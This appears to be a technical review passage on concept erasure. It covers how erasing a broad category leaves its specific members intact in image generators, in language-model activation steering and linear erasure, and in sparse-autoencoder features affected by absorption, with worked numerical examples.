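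According to the limitations section, the study covers methods with a closed-form solution, such as UCE, and excludes those based on fine-tuning. But the main results include ESD and AdvUnlearn, which are fine-tuning methods. Both are missing from most of the example pictures and from the appendix's category results, so perhaps the researchers added them late and forgot to update the text. Their scores are close enough to the others that the distinction hardly matters for this test.

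The base models are a bigger limitation. All three versions of Stable Diffusion date from 2022, and the paper gives results by category only for v1.4.

### Erasing variants one after another

If erasing a general name doesn't remove the specific concepts under it, a developer could erase all of those concepts too. Saha and colleagues tried this with objects and their variants. They erased "red couch", "large couch" and the other couch variants, either all at once or one after another, and then prompted the model for a couch.

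Erasing the 63 variants one after another worked considerably better than erasing them all in a single edit. After the single edit, the models still drew couches and teddy bears. After successive edits, none of the four methods in the example pictures produced a teddy bear, although RECE and MACE still produced things that looked like couches.

The paper doesn't explain the difference, but UCE's formula predicts a small advantage for successive edits. Suppose the variants have nearly identical text vectors of length 1 and share the same replacement. One edit leaves λ/(1 + λ) of the gap between the old output and the replacement's output, where λ is the weight of the penalty on changing the model. So n successive edits leave (λ/(1 + λ))ⁿ of the gap, whereas one joint edit of all n variants leaves λ/(n + λ). With λ = 0.1 and two variants, that is 0.8 percent against 4.8 percent. But with 63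 variants, even the joint edit would leave less than 0.2 percent, so this simple model can't explain why couches still appeared.

Successive edits may also work by gradually destroying what the variants have in common. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* reports that as more celebrities were erased, Stable Diffusion became worse at drawing any person, because the edits also suppressed features that all people share. This would help a developer who wants the whole category gone, but the damage might extend beyond the category. For this comparison, Saha and colleagues report only how often the target still appeared, so the 63 successive edits may also have ruined the model's ability to draw many other things.

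Erasing related terms together can help, however. Amara and colleagues found that erasing an object along with its paraphrases removed it more effectively than erasing the object alone. Pictures of neighbouring concepts also had fewer visible flaws, scoring 78.3 percent for quality compared with 71.9. The researchers didn't test successive edits.

The couch experiment doesn't answer the main question either, because every variant contains the word "couch". It doesn't show whether erasing "bicycle", "car", "bus" and so on in turn would remove vehicles that weren't listed.

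### Newer image generators

No published study appears to have repeated SEE's category test on the newer image generators SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 or Flux. Dai and colleagues used the benchmark in 2026, but on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They copied the scores of the six older methods from the original paper, so their table does not independently confirm those scores.

Many older methods don't run on the newer models. *GEM* (2026) reports a failed attempt to apply UCE to SD3, which combines the outputs of two kinds of text encoder before the layers that UCE would edit. It also excludes Receler and another method because they, or their available code, did not work on Flux or SD3.

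Even where the older methods run, they can fail to remove the concept they target. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), Flux still drew buildings with the features of a church after a UCE edit meant to turn churches into factories. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) compared several methods for removing nudity from Flux. Detections of exposed female breasts fell from 177 to 46 with UCE, but only to 132 with ESD. A category test on Flux would therefore need to report how well the edit removed the category's own name, which SEE did not do.

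*DyME* (2025) comes closest to a second test of this kind, using fictional characters. Its benchmark, ErasureBench-H, groups characters into series and series into brands. For example, Mickey Mouse belongs to *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*, which belongs to Disney. In a case study on Stable Diffusion, more characters still appeared in the images as the erasure target widened from one character to a series and then to a brand. This fits the comparison between cats and vehicles, although characters belong to a brand rather than being kinds of it.

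### Violence, nudity and weapons

SEE contains only harmless objects, and there seems to be no equivalent for the categories that safety teams most want to remove. Nobody appears to have erased "weapon" or "violence" and then measured how often the model still draws each member of that category.

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. In their example pictures, two existing methods, SAFREE and TRCE, removed bloodshed when the target was violence but left gunfights and riots. They argue that a single signal can represent a narrow concept such as Pikachu but not one with so many forms. Their own method represents a category by several reference points. When they increased the number of points from 1 to 16, a detector found less nudity, as one would expect if a single point misses part of the category. However, the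 pictures also matched their prompts less well.

They also give overall rates for Stable Diffusion v1.4 on I2P, a set of 4,703 user prompts for testing unsafe image generation. For the violence prompts, a detector flagged 40.1 percent of the unedited model's images, 14.2 percent after RECE and 6.3 percent after ESD. For the illegal activity prompts, the rate fell from 19.4 percent to 6.1 percent with RECE but only to 16.7 percent with ESD.

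The leak rates for violence, 35 percent with RECE and 16 percent with ESD, are far below the roughly 90 percent in SEE, but this doesn't show that the edits remove specific kinds of violence better. The detector flags any inappropriate image, whatever it shows, so the overall rate could be low even if the edit had no effect on one kind of violence. The prompts also come from users and were not designed to cover each kind of violence equally.

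Researchers disagree about which of these categories is hardest to remove. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that every method it tested worked well on ordinary nudity prompts but poorly on violence and illegal activity, and attributed this to the more complex structure of those concepts. In Cai and colleagues' figures, however, ESD left more sexual images (16.4 percent) than violent ones. The two papers selected different prompts, and the first used a separate detector for nudity, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

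Studies of weapons usually erase a particular weapon by name. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) erased "gun" from three versions of Stable Diffusion, after which prompts for guns succeeded at most 4 percent of the time. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) erased guns, knives and drugs from a version of Flux, and generated its own test prompts because there was no established benchmark. These results show that a developer can remove guns by targeting them directly, but not whether erasing "weapon" would also remove guns.

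*GrOCE* (2025) comes closer to a category test. It erases "monster" and then prompts for a mummy, a zombie, a Hydra and a Chimera, and it erases "violence" and then prompts for two men fighting. But these are single example pictures, chosen to illustrate a method that is designed to extend the edit to related concepts, so they don't show how often a model could still draw a zombie after an ordinary edit.

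## Removing a category's direction from a language model's activations

When a developer removes "animal" from a language model's activations by projection or steering, how much of "dog" is also removed depends on where the features that distinguish dogs lie relative to the animal direction.

### Where members sit relative to their category

Much of the work on this geometry starts from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025). The paper's theory concerns the last step of a language model, which scores every token in the vocabulary. Each token has a fixed vector, called its unembedding vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the final activation. Tokens with higher scores get higher probabilities.

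Park and colleagues estimate a vector ℓ for each concept from the unembedding vectors of the words that belong to it. Their main result, which *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* restates, is that for a category and its member

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(dog) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

The vector for "dog" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a refinement perpendicular to it. The "dog" and "animal" vectors are not perpendicular to each other, because the first includes the second. A category's vector is also perpendicular to the difference between the vectors of two of its members, such as "dog" and "cat". Likewise, the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the step from "mammal" to "dog". These relationships hold after whitening, a rescaling that makes the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in every direction.

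In 2024, Park and colleagues tested the theory on 957 WordNet concepts in Google's Gemma model. The version of the paper they published in 2025 adds Meta's LLaMA-3.

If the result holds, deleting the animal component from an activation leaves the part specific to dogs unchanged, so the activation still distinguishes a dog from a cat. But the animal component also raises the scores of all animal words together, so deleting it should make "dog" and "cat" less likely relative to "rock" without changing their odds against each other. Whether the model still writes "dog" depends on how much of that word's lead over non-animal words came from the animal component.

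*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes how much the result reveals about the model. It found the same right angles for opposites such as joy and sadness, for categories of random objects, and for untrained unembedding vectors. Almost any two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. In n dimensions, the cosine between them averages zero and typically differs from zero by only 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for the Gemma model's 2,048 dimensions.

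A made-up category shows how little the relation requires. Suppose three tokens have vectors a, b and c of length 1, all at right angles, and someone declares them members of one category. If the category's vector is their average, m = (a + b + c)/3, then m·a and m·m both equal 1/3, so m·(a − m) = 0. (The article adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, in which case the relation fails, but the argument still works with the average.)

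This criticism weakens the claim that the model has learned a taxonomy, but not the prediction about erasure, which it arguably strengthens. If even arbitrary categories have members whose distinguishing features are at right angles to the category's vector, then deleting that vector should usually leave those features intact.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace the geometry to word statistics. Words that are close together in WordNet also tend to appear near each other in text. In the curve Nava and Wyart fitted, this association shrinks by about 70 percent with each step between the words in the taxonomy. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, this pattern is enough to organise the vectors of word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words around it. The strongest directions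 separate broad branches, such as animals and plants, and weaker ones separate finer branches, such as birds and fish.

The unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B show much the same pattern. Nava and Wyart conclude that the right angles are approximate and that the model can produce them without a special mechanism for hierarchies. This makes little difference to erasure, because the directions in their analysis are at right angles to one another by construction. Deleting the direction that separates animals from plants would therefore leave the one that separates birds from fish.

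### Categories in the middle layers

These results concern fixed vectors for single tokens, but steering changes activations inside the network, where a name may span several tokens. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied the middle layers of four models, using names such as "Babe Ruth", who belongs under "baseball player". Their five taxonomies cover places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. (The places are linked by "is part of" instead of "is a kind of".)

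For each taxonomy and level, they learned a linear map between the activations of members and those of their parents, and used it to calculate a vector for each parent. They then tested the vectors on branches of the taxonomy left out of the training data. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors identified the right parent for 52 percent of research topics and 93 percent of organisations, and the other taxonomies fell in between.

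The maps needed only about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have 3,000 to 5,000, and each taxonomy had its own set of dimensions. Each set covers many parent categories, so its size doesn't show how many dimensions a single category takes up.

Sakata and colleagues also used the vectors to edit the model. Given "Paris is part of", they subtracted the vector for "part of France" from the activation for "Paris", added the one for "part of Germany", and checked whether the model now preferred "Germany". The edits worked for 67 percent of places but only 35 percent of research topics. One edit changed the sport the model gave for Hank Aaron to soccer, but another failed to change LeBron James's from basketball to tennis.

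A category's vector can therefore change which category the model assigns to a member. But these edits replace one category with another, and the test doesn't measure whether the model can still name or describe the member.

### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which edits activations so that, provably, no linear classifier can predict the concept from them better than a classifier that always gives the same answer. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight and adds up the results, which is how many probes work.

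The guarantee that no linear classifier can beat a constant score holds exactly when every class has the same average activation. To remove "animal", the edit must therefore make the average activation over animal texts equal the average over other texts. Any linear score then has the same average in both classes. Classifiers usually minimize a convex loss, and replacing a varying score with its average never increases the expected value of such a loss, so a constant score does at least as well as any other linear score. If the class averages differ, some linear classifier can do better than a constant score.

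Many edits would satisfy this condition, and LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. For an activation x, with μ the average over all texts, the edited activation is

x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W whitens the activation, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ (the pseudoinverse of W) undoes the whitening. The edit subtracts the result from the original activation. For a yes-or-no concept such as "animal", this removes one dimension.

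The method can change a language model's behavior. *LEACE* applied it to parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several models. An edit at one layer alters the input to the next, so the researchers fitted the edits in order from the first layer to the last. LLaMA 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing random dimensions left it at 0.69. But part of speech is an extremely broad concept, and the researchers recommend tests on much narrower ones.

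### A worked example

Suppose activations have three coordinates. The first encodes "animal", the second separates mammals from birds, and the third encodes size. A developer removes "animal" by deleting the first coordinate.

| Concept | Before | After | Score with (0, 3, 2) after | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (4, 3, 2) | (0, 3, 2) | 13 | 3.6 |
| Cat | (4, 3, −2) | (0, 3, −2) | 5 | 3.6 |
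| Eagle | (4, −3, 2) | (0, −3, 2) | −5 | 3.6 |
| Sparrow | (4, −3, −2) | (0, −3, −2) | −13 | 3.6 |
| Rock | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Before the edit, the animals average (4, 0, 0) and the rock is at (0, 0, 0). Afterwards both averages are (0, 0, 0), so the edit has linearly erased "animal". (LEACE would give the same result here, except that it would set the first coordinate to its overall average of 3.2 instead of zero.)

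The dog is still easy to find with a linear readout. Weights of (0, 3, 2) give it a score of 13, against 5 for the cat and 0 for the rock. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the label "animal".

"Animal" is also still recoverable, because every animal's vector has a length of 3.6, while the rock's is zero. Length is not a linear function of the coordinates, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they could in principle use the remaining coordinates to detect that the text is about an animal.

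Even a linear classifier can succeed if it is applied to only some of the members. The dog and the cat now average (0, 3, 0), which a linear classifier can easily separate from the rock. The average of all four animals matched the rock only because the mammals and birds cancelled each other out. Linear erasure constrains the average of a category's members, but any individual member can still lie far from it.

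### What the guarantee leaves out

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a similar problem with subgroups in real data, though in image embeddings (the vectors that an image model produces) rather than language models. In one test, they used LEACE to hide whether a patient's X-ray showed a chest tube, a feature strongly associated with the diagnosis. Across all patients, an attacker with the edited embeddings did worse at identifying who had a tube than one who guessed from the diagnosis alone. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the embeddings still revealed who had a tube.

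They also prove that this conflict arises in any data where a yes-or-no concept is associated with another yes-or-no label. No edit can then hide the concept linearly both overall and within each value of the label without destroying all linear information about the label.

An experiment in *LEACE* with BERT, an older language model, supports the same conclusion. The researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The gap between how often it correctly classified women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. A linear classifier could no longer detect gender across the biographies as a whole, but some information about it had probably survived within professions.

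He and colleagues add that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the edit. Averages that match exactly on one sample will differ somewhat on new text. They may differ a lot if the sample omits some members of the category, so an edit fitted to texts about cars and trucks has no guarantee for texts about bicycles.

A developer could give LEACE a separate label for each member rather than one for the whole category. LEACE would then have to give the dog, cat, eagle, sparrow and rock the same average, which in the example would collapse all three coordinates. The number of dimensions removed grows with the number of labels. Erasing 18 parts of speech from BERT removed 17 dimensions. The lowest level of the organism taxonomy that Sakata and colleagues used has 461 entries, so erasing them all, with one more label for everything else, could remove up to 461 dimensions.

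### If the directions are not at right angles

Real features may not line up as neatly as the example's coordinates. Suppose the feature that distinguishes dogs from other animals has a cosine of c with the animal direction. Projecting out the animal direction shortens this feature to √(1 − c²) of its original length. The feature keeps 95 percent of its length at c = 0.3, 87 percent at c = 0.5, and 44 percent at c = 0.9. Removing a category's direction completely removes a member's own features only if they lie exactly along that direction.

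Deviations from exact right angles therefore make little difference to whether the category's members survive, but they matter more for unintended effects on other concepts. For example, the activation for "zoo" or "vet" probably has some component along the animal direction, and the projection removes that too.

### Projecting and subtracting

Steering usually uses a difference-of-means vector. The developer runs the model on texts that express the target and on texts that don't, averages the activations at a chosen layer for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. In the example, this gives r = (4, 0, 0).

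Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, set out two common ways to use such a vector. Activation addition changes x to x + αr, where a negative α suppresses the target. Directional ablation changes x to x − r(r·x), which projects the direction out, provided that r first has its length scaled to 1. (The vector can also come from a sparse autoencoder's latent instead of a difference of means.)

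The choice matters for the category's members. Suppose the model is about to write "dog", so the final activation is (4, 3, 2). Assume also that each word's unembedding vector equals its concept's vector in the example. The word with the highest score is the most likely.

| Word | No edit | "Animal" projected out | Twice the "animal" vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 29 | 13 | −3 |
| cat | 21 | 5 | −11 |
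| eagle | 11 | −5 | −21 |
| sparrow | 3 | −13 | −29 |
| rock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Projection takes 16 points off every animal, but "dog" still scores highest because its own features add 13. Subtracting the vector twice makes the animal coordinate negative, and "rock" then scores higher than "dog". This switch happens when the developer subtracts about 1.8 times the vector. "Dog" stays 8 points ahead of "cat" throughout, as the theory of Park and colleagues predicts.

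So a strong enough category edit can suppress the category's members without changing the features that distinguish them. Members whose distinguishing features are stronger need a stronger edit. With an activation of (4, 6, 4), and a word with the same vector, the developer would have to subtract more than four times the category's vector before the word fell below "rock".

These figures apply to an edit just before the model's output. An earlier edit passes through further layers, which can amplify or undo it.

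Strong edits also damage the model's output. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, found that increasing the steering strength generally makes the model express the target more, but that beyond a certain point the model follows instructions less well and writes less fluently. A developer who strengthens an edit to remove a category's most distinctive members may therefore degrade the output before those members disappear.

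### How the examples shape the vector

In the example, the animal vector came from two mammals and two birds. If the developer had used only the dog and the cat, the difference of means would have been (4, 3, 0), which mixes "animal" with "mammal".

| Concept | Before | After projecting out (4, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (4, 3, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Cat | (4, 3, −2) | (0, 0, −2) |
| Eagle | (4, −3, 2) | (2.88, −3.84, 2) |
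| Sparrow | (4, −3, −2) | (2.88, −3.84, −2) |
| Rock | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The edit removes everything from the dog and the cat except their size, but the birds keep 72 percent of their animal coordinate, so the edit would look successful in a test on only dogs and cats. A vehicle vector built mostly from cars could miss bicycles in the same way.

Balanced examples help, but a plain average may still not be the best category vector. Sakata and colleagues tested the average of the members' activations as the parent's vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, these averages identified the right parent in 29 to 47 percent of cases, depending on the taxonomy, compared with 52 to 93 percent for the learned vectors. Swapping edits succeeded 5 to 42 percent of the time with the averages, compared with 35 to 67 percent with the learned vectors. This baseline doesn't subtract an average over other text, so a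 difference of means might do better.

The context of the examples matters too. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in prompts that called for thinking about each word in different ways, such as its sensory properties or a typical situation involving it. They measured how each activation moved from its position in a neutral prompt. The activations moved in many different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation. Steering with a single vector is thus a useful approximation, but it leaves out meaningful structure. The directions varied less for concrete words than for abstract ones, which may make "bicycle" an easier target than "vehicle".

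Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured how much such variation hurts steering. "Rank-1" means the edit uses a single direction. They built vectors for 20 concepts, such as talking about everything in terms of cooking. For each concept, they used 500 pairs of responses, from 100 questions with five pairs of contrasting instructions per question.

They define a concept's granularity as the average cosine between difference vectors from the same question, divided by the average cosine between all the difference vectors. If the vectors for one question have an average cosine of 0.8 but the overall average is 0.4, the granularity is 2. High granularity means that the concept's direction changes from question to question. The word is misleading, because a concept with high granularity is not necessarily specific.

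Concepts with higher granularity were harder to steer. Granularity correlated moderately with the best result the search found (−0.46) and with the number of attempts needed to get close to it (0.44). Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single direction often exists but can take many attempts to find.

A category with varied members might well have high granularity, since a text about trams could produce a different vector from a text about bicycles. But the study didn't test this. Its concepts are styles and attitudes, and its questions are not instances of those concepts.

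### Removing more than one direction

If a category takes up several dimensions, a developer can weaken all of them. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, do this with a matrix called a conceptor:

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

R records how strongly the activations for a concept extend in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and α sets how much of the space the conceptor C covers. Multiplying an activation by C keeps the concept's main directions, and multiplying by I − C suppresses them.

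For the four animals in the example, R has the values 16, 9 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With α = 1, I − C keeps 6 percent of the animal coordinate, 10 percent of the mammal coordinate and 20 percent of the size coordinate. The dog becomes roughly (0.24, 0.3, 0.4), and its score with the (0, 3, 2) readout falls to 1.7, compared with 13 after the simple projection. Unlike removing a single direction, applying the conceptor shrinks the features that distinguish members from one another. But it also shrinks the size coordinate of every other concept, including rock, by 80 percent.

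Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested conceptors on sentiment, political leaning and depression in three small language models. The subspaces for these concepts overlapped little, with scores of about 0.19 to 0.34 on a scale where 1 means identical. The subspaces for two narrower political topics, abortion and LGBTQ rights, overlapped more, at about 0.50. Suppressing one topic is therefore likely to suppress part of a closely related one too, which would help a developer remove a whole category but make it harder to keep part of it.

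Conceptors also produced degenerate outputs 13 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for methods that add a vector. The study did not erase a general category and then check whether its members remained.

### Steering towards broad and specific targets

Xu and colleagues' benchmark, SteerEval, tests steering at three levels of detail. It covers language features, sentiment and personality, with eight targets per level in each. For redundancy, the broadest target is for the model to write more redundantly. At the middle level, it should restate each point immediately in other words, and at the most specific level, it should include the string "(i.e.,".

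GPT-4.1-mini gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 4, for how well it expressed the target, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one very low rating sharply lowers it. On Gemma-2-9B, difference-of-means steering scored 2.76 at the broadest level and 0.07 at the most specific one. RePS, a method that trains its steering vector, fell less steeply, from 2.94 to 1.72. Asking for the target in the prompt scored around 3 at every level.

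The scores in the paper's main table give slightly different averages for difference-of-means steering, about 3.00 and 0.09, but the drop is just as large. In the same table, the unsteered model averages 0.07 at the most specific level, so the steering had almost no effect there.

SteerEval tests whether steering can promote a target at each level, using a separate vector for each target. It doesn't test whether suppressing a broad target also removes the specific ones, so it doesn't show that activation edits work on categories but fail on their members. To promote "(i.e.,", the vector must lead the model to that exact string, whereas an edit that suppresses redundancy could remove the string without representing it.

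SteerEval's levels also run from a general intention to exact wording, so they aren't a taxonomy. Writing "(i.e.," is one way to be redundant, whereas a bicycle is a kind of vehicle and can itself be described in many ways.

The benchmark's targets could support a test in the other direction, since it is easy to count how often "(i.e.," appears after an edit against redundancy. But the unsteered model hardly ever produces such strings, so the test would need prompts that normally elicit them.

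Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, suppress categories in language models, including news topics such as sport and business. They mask the neurons (single coordinates of an activation) that respond most strongly to a topic. This also harms the model's performance on other topics, because many of those neurons respond to several topics. Changing a neuron only while its value was in the range typical of the target topic reduced that harm by up to 25 percentage points.

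Their measurements show how much an edit affects other categories, but not how much it affects individual members of the edited category. They score each topic as a whole, so an edit that slightly weakened every sport could get the same score as one that removed football and left chess.

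## Sparse-autoencoder features that leave out their own members

Projection removes the "animal" component from every activation that has one. Switching off a sparse autoencoder's "animal" latent removes only what that latent contributed, so it has no effect when the latent is inactive. Sparse autoencoders tend to learn category latents that don't activate on some of the category's members. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

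### How switching off a latent works

An SAE's encoder turns an activation a into a list of latents f, and its decoder turns the latents back into an approximation â:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has its own row in W_enc, which determines when it is active, and its own column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The row and the column don't have to match. The standard training loss is

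‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises latent activity, which pushes the SAE to describe each activation with few latents. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer designs, such as TopK SAEs, drop the second term and keep only the k most active latents. Neither kind of training rewards a latent for being active on every animal.

After setting a latent to zero and decoding the rest, developers often add the original reconstruction error, a − â, back. Everything then cancels except the latent's own contribution, and the edited activation is

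a − fᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the latent's column in W_dec. Any part of the concept that the SAE failed to capture survives the edit, because it sits in the error that the developer adds back.

Stronger edits don't affect inactive latents either. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, sets latents to negative values, but only where they are already active. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026), which edits image generators, follows the earlier method SAeUron and multiplies the chosen latents by a negative number, so a latent at zero stays at zero.

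### Why one latent is cheaper than two

Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and every text about dogs activates both with strength 1. An SAE could learn one latent for each direction. It could also learn a dog latent that adds both directions to the reconstruction, and an animal latent whose encoder row is "animal" minus "dog". On a dog text, that animal latent's input is 1 − 1 = 0, so it does not activate.

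| On a text about dogs | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Animal latent | 1 | 0 |
| Dog latent | 1 | 1 |
| Total activity | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction | animal + dog | animal + dog |
| Left after switching off the animal latent | dog | animal + dog |

Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but absorption uses half the activity. If 20 of 100 texts concern other animals and 5 concern dogs, separate latents have a total activity of 20 + 2 × 5 = 30, and absorption has 25. (Many SAEs keep decoder columns at length 1. The dog latent must then reach √2 to add both directions, which gives a total of about 27, still less than 30.)

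The last row of the table shows that, with absorption, switching off the animal latent leaves the dog text unchanged. Even an ideal SAE, with separate latents for animal and dog, keeps whatever distinguishes a dog. Absorption therefore makes category removal worse, but fixing it would only make the SAE as effective as projection at removing a category.

Chanin and colleagues prove the saving for every degree of absorption δ between 0 (none) and 1 (full). On a dog text the animal latent has the value 1 − δ, and the expected activity of the two latents is

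p_dog(2 − δ) + p_other

where p_dog is the share of texts about dogs and p_other the share about other animals. This falls as δ rises, provided that dogs appear at all, while the reconstruction stays perfect. The proof compares only solutions of this one form, so it shows which of them the loss favours, not that training will always find it.

Training produced this behavior in the paper's toy model. The data had four features in 50 dimensions, one active 25 percent of the time and the others 5 percent each, and the SAE had four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features appeared only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent was inactive whenever the rarer feature was present. The two features outside the hierarchy were each still tracked cleanly by a separate latent. A similar experiment with a variant of the TopK design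 gave the same pattern, although that variant's loss does not penalize activity.

Absorption can also be partial. When the category's strength varied between examples, its latent reached only 0.22 on a member where it should have reached 1.00, so switching the latent off would remove about a fifth of the category's signal. On examples where that strength fell to 0.75, the latent didn't activate at all, and switching it off would remove none of the signal. When the member appeared without the category 5 percent of the time, the latent reached 0.67. Absorption should therefore be strongest for members that always carry the category's signal.

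### "Short" and "starts with S"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using spelling, because the correct label for every word is known. The category is "starts with S" and the members are words such as "short". They prompted Gemma-2-2B with examples like "tartan has the first letter: T" and found that no latent in the public SAEs they tested matched a linear probe trained to read the first letter from the activations.

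One latent looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of S-words it catches with the share of its detections that are correct). But it did not activate on "short", and a latent for variants of that word activated instead. The "short" latent had about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with the letter direction but was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the letter signal.

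Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, while switching off any other latent had little effect. After the researchers removed the letter direction from the "short" latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using category information carried by the latent for a single word.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at a time. This creates a trade-off for developers, because a larger SAE is more likely to have a latent for a rare member such as "unicycle", but that latent is also more likely to absorb the category.

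*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that the main latent for "s" in a smaller SAE, with about 4,000 latents, was active on 77 percent of the words that start with "s" and missed 682 test words. Switching the latent off would not affect those 682 words. It would affect words that the developer meant to keep, because 24 percent of the words that activated it start with another letter.

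Sometimes no other latent replaces the category's latent, so not every miss is absorption. When one does, the words it covers are rarely a neat subset of the category. In the example, a latent for "st" replaced the one for "s", but neither latent's set of words contained the other's. Each absorbing latent also accounted for only about 1 percent of the missed words, so finding one or two of these latents would recover very few words.

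### How to measure absorption

Chanin and colleagues count a word as absorbed if the probe classifies its first letter correctly, all of the letter's main latents are inactive, and one other latent clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer. That latent must also point slightly towards the letter direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. The measure is conservative because it misses cases where several other latents represent the letter together or the main latent is weakened but still active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later position in the prompt.

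Karvonen and colleagues replace the count with a share. If M is the amount of letter signal that the main latents contribute and A is the amount from absorbing latents, a word's score is

A / (A + M)

A word like "short" scores 1 if its main latent does not activate, and 0.78 if that latent supplies 0.22 of a total of 1. Words without absorption score 0, and the final score is the average over all words the probe recognises. This version works at every layer and captures partial absorption. But the listed settings don't require a minimum contribution from another latent, so the score may also include some accidental overlap.

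The benchmark covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents each. Absorption got worse with size in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE.

Both measures use only first letters. Karvonen and colleagues name pigs and mammals as a pair where absorption should occur, and the argument about the loss applies equally to that pair. But neither paper reports an absorption rate for animals, vehicles or weapons.

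### Experiments on removal

The arithmetic of the edit implies that absorbed members survive the removal of their category, but no published experiment appears to have switched off a category's latent and checked which members remained.

The closest test is in the appendix of *A is for Absorption*. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter, set the latent for a random new letter to its usual value, and checked which letter Gemma gave. The edit often worked with the best SAEs, which were in layers 7 to 9. But it worked completely on some words and had no effect on others, which the averages don't show. SAEs with 16,000 latents also worked better than those with 65,000. Absorption would produce both results, but the researchers didn't check whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

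SAEBench includes three removal tests, none of which involves a category and its members. One switches off the latents for a profession, such as dentist, and checks whether probes can no longer detect that profession but still detect others, such as architect. Another removes gender from a classifier that should predict professions. Karvonen and colleagues chose to set latents to zero in these tests because zeroing removes a concept completely only if the developer has found all the latents that represent it. A category with absorbed members does not meet that condition. The third test suppresses 10 or 20 latents linked to hazardous biology and measures accuracy on questions about the subject. It gives one score for the whole domain, so a topic that survived intact could go unnoticed.

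The tests on image generators also target one named concept at a time. Baker removed each of 20 objects from SDXL, choosing up to 64 latents per object. Two of the objects, birds and horses, are categories, but the prompts had the form "A Birds image in Surrealism style", and none named a specific kind, such as a sparrow. As a safeguard, the method sets the strength of the edit with a probe that reads the raw activations, so it can detect parts of the object that the chosen latents missed.

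*SAeUron* (2025) trained an SAE on pictures in 25 of 50 artistic styles and then tried to remove each of the 50. Removal succeeded 99.76 percent of the time for the styles in the training data and 51 percent of the time for the others. The paper presents the second figure as evidence of generalisation, which is fair because the SAE was not trained on those styles. But the figure also suggests that when a developer removes a category, members missing from the SAE's training data may survive about half the time, even if the developer targets them by name.

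### Splitting and hedging

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one general latent with several narrower ones. For example, Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with separate latents for words starting with a capital L and with a lowercase l. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) formally defines splitting as dividing the general latent's inputs among narrower latents that keep its direction. In absorption, the general latent keeps its direction but loses some inputs to a latent with a different direction. The paper measures the loss as the share of the general feature's squared activity that falls on the lost inputs. In the dog example this share is 5/25, so switching off the animal latent would miss 20 percent of the "animal" signal.

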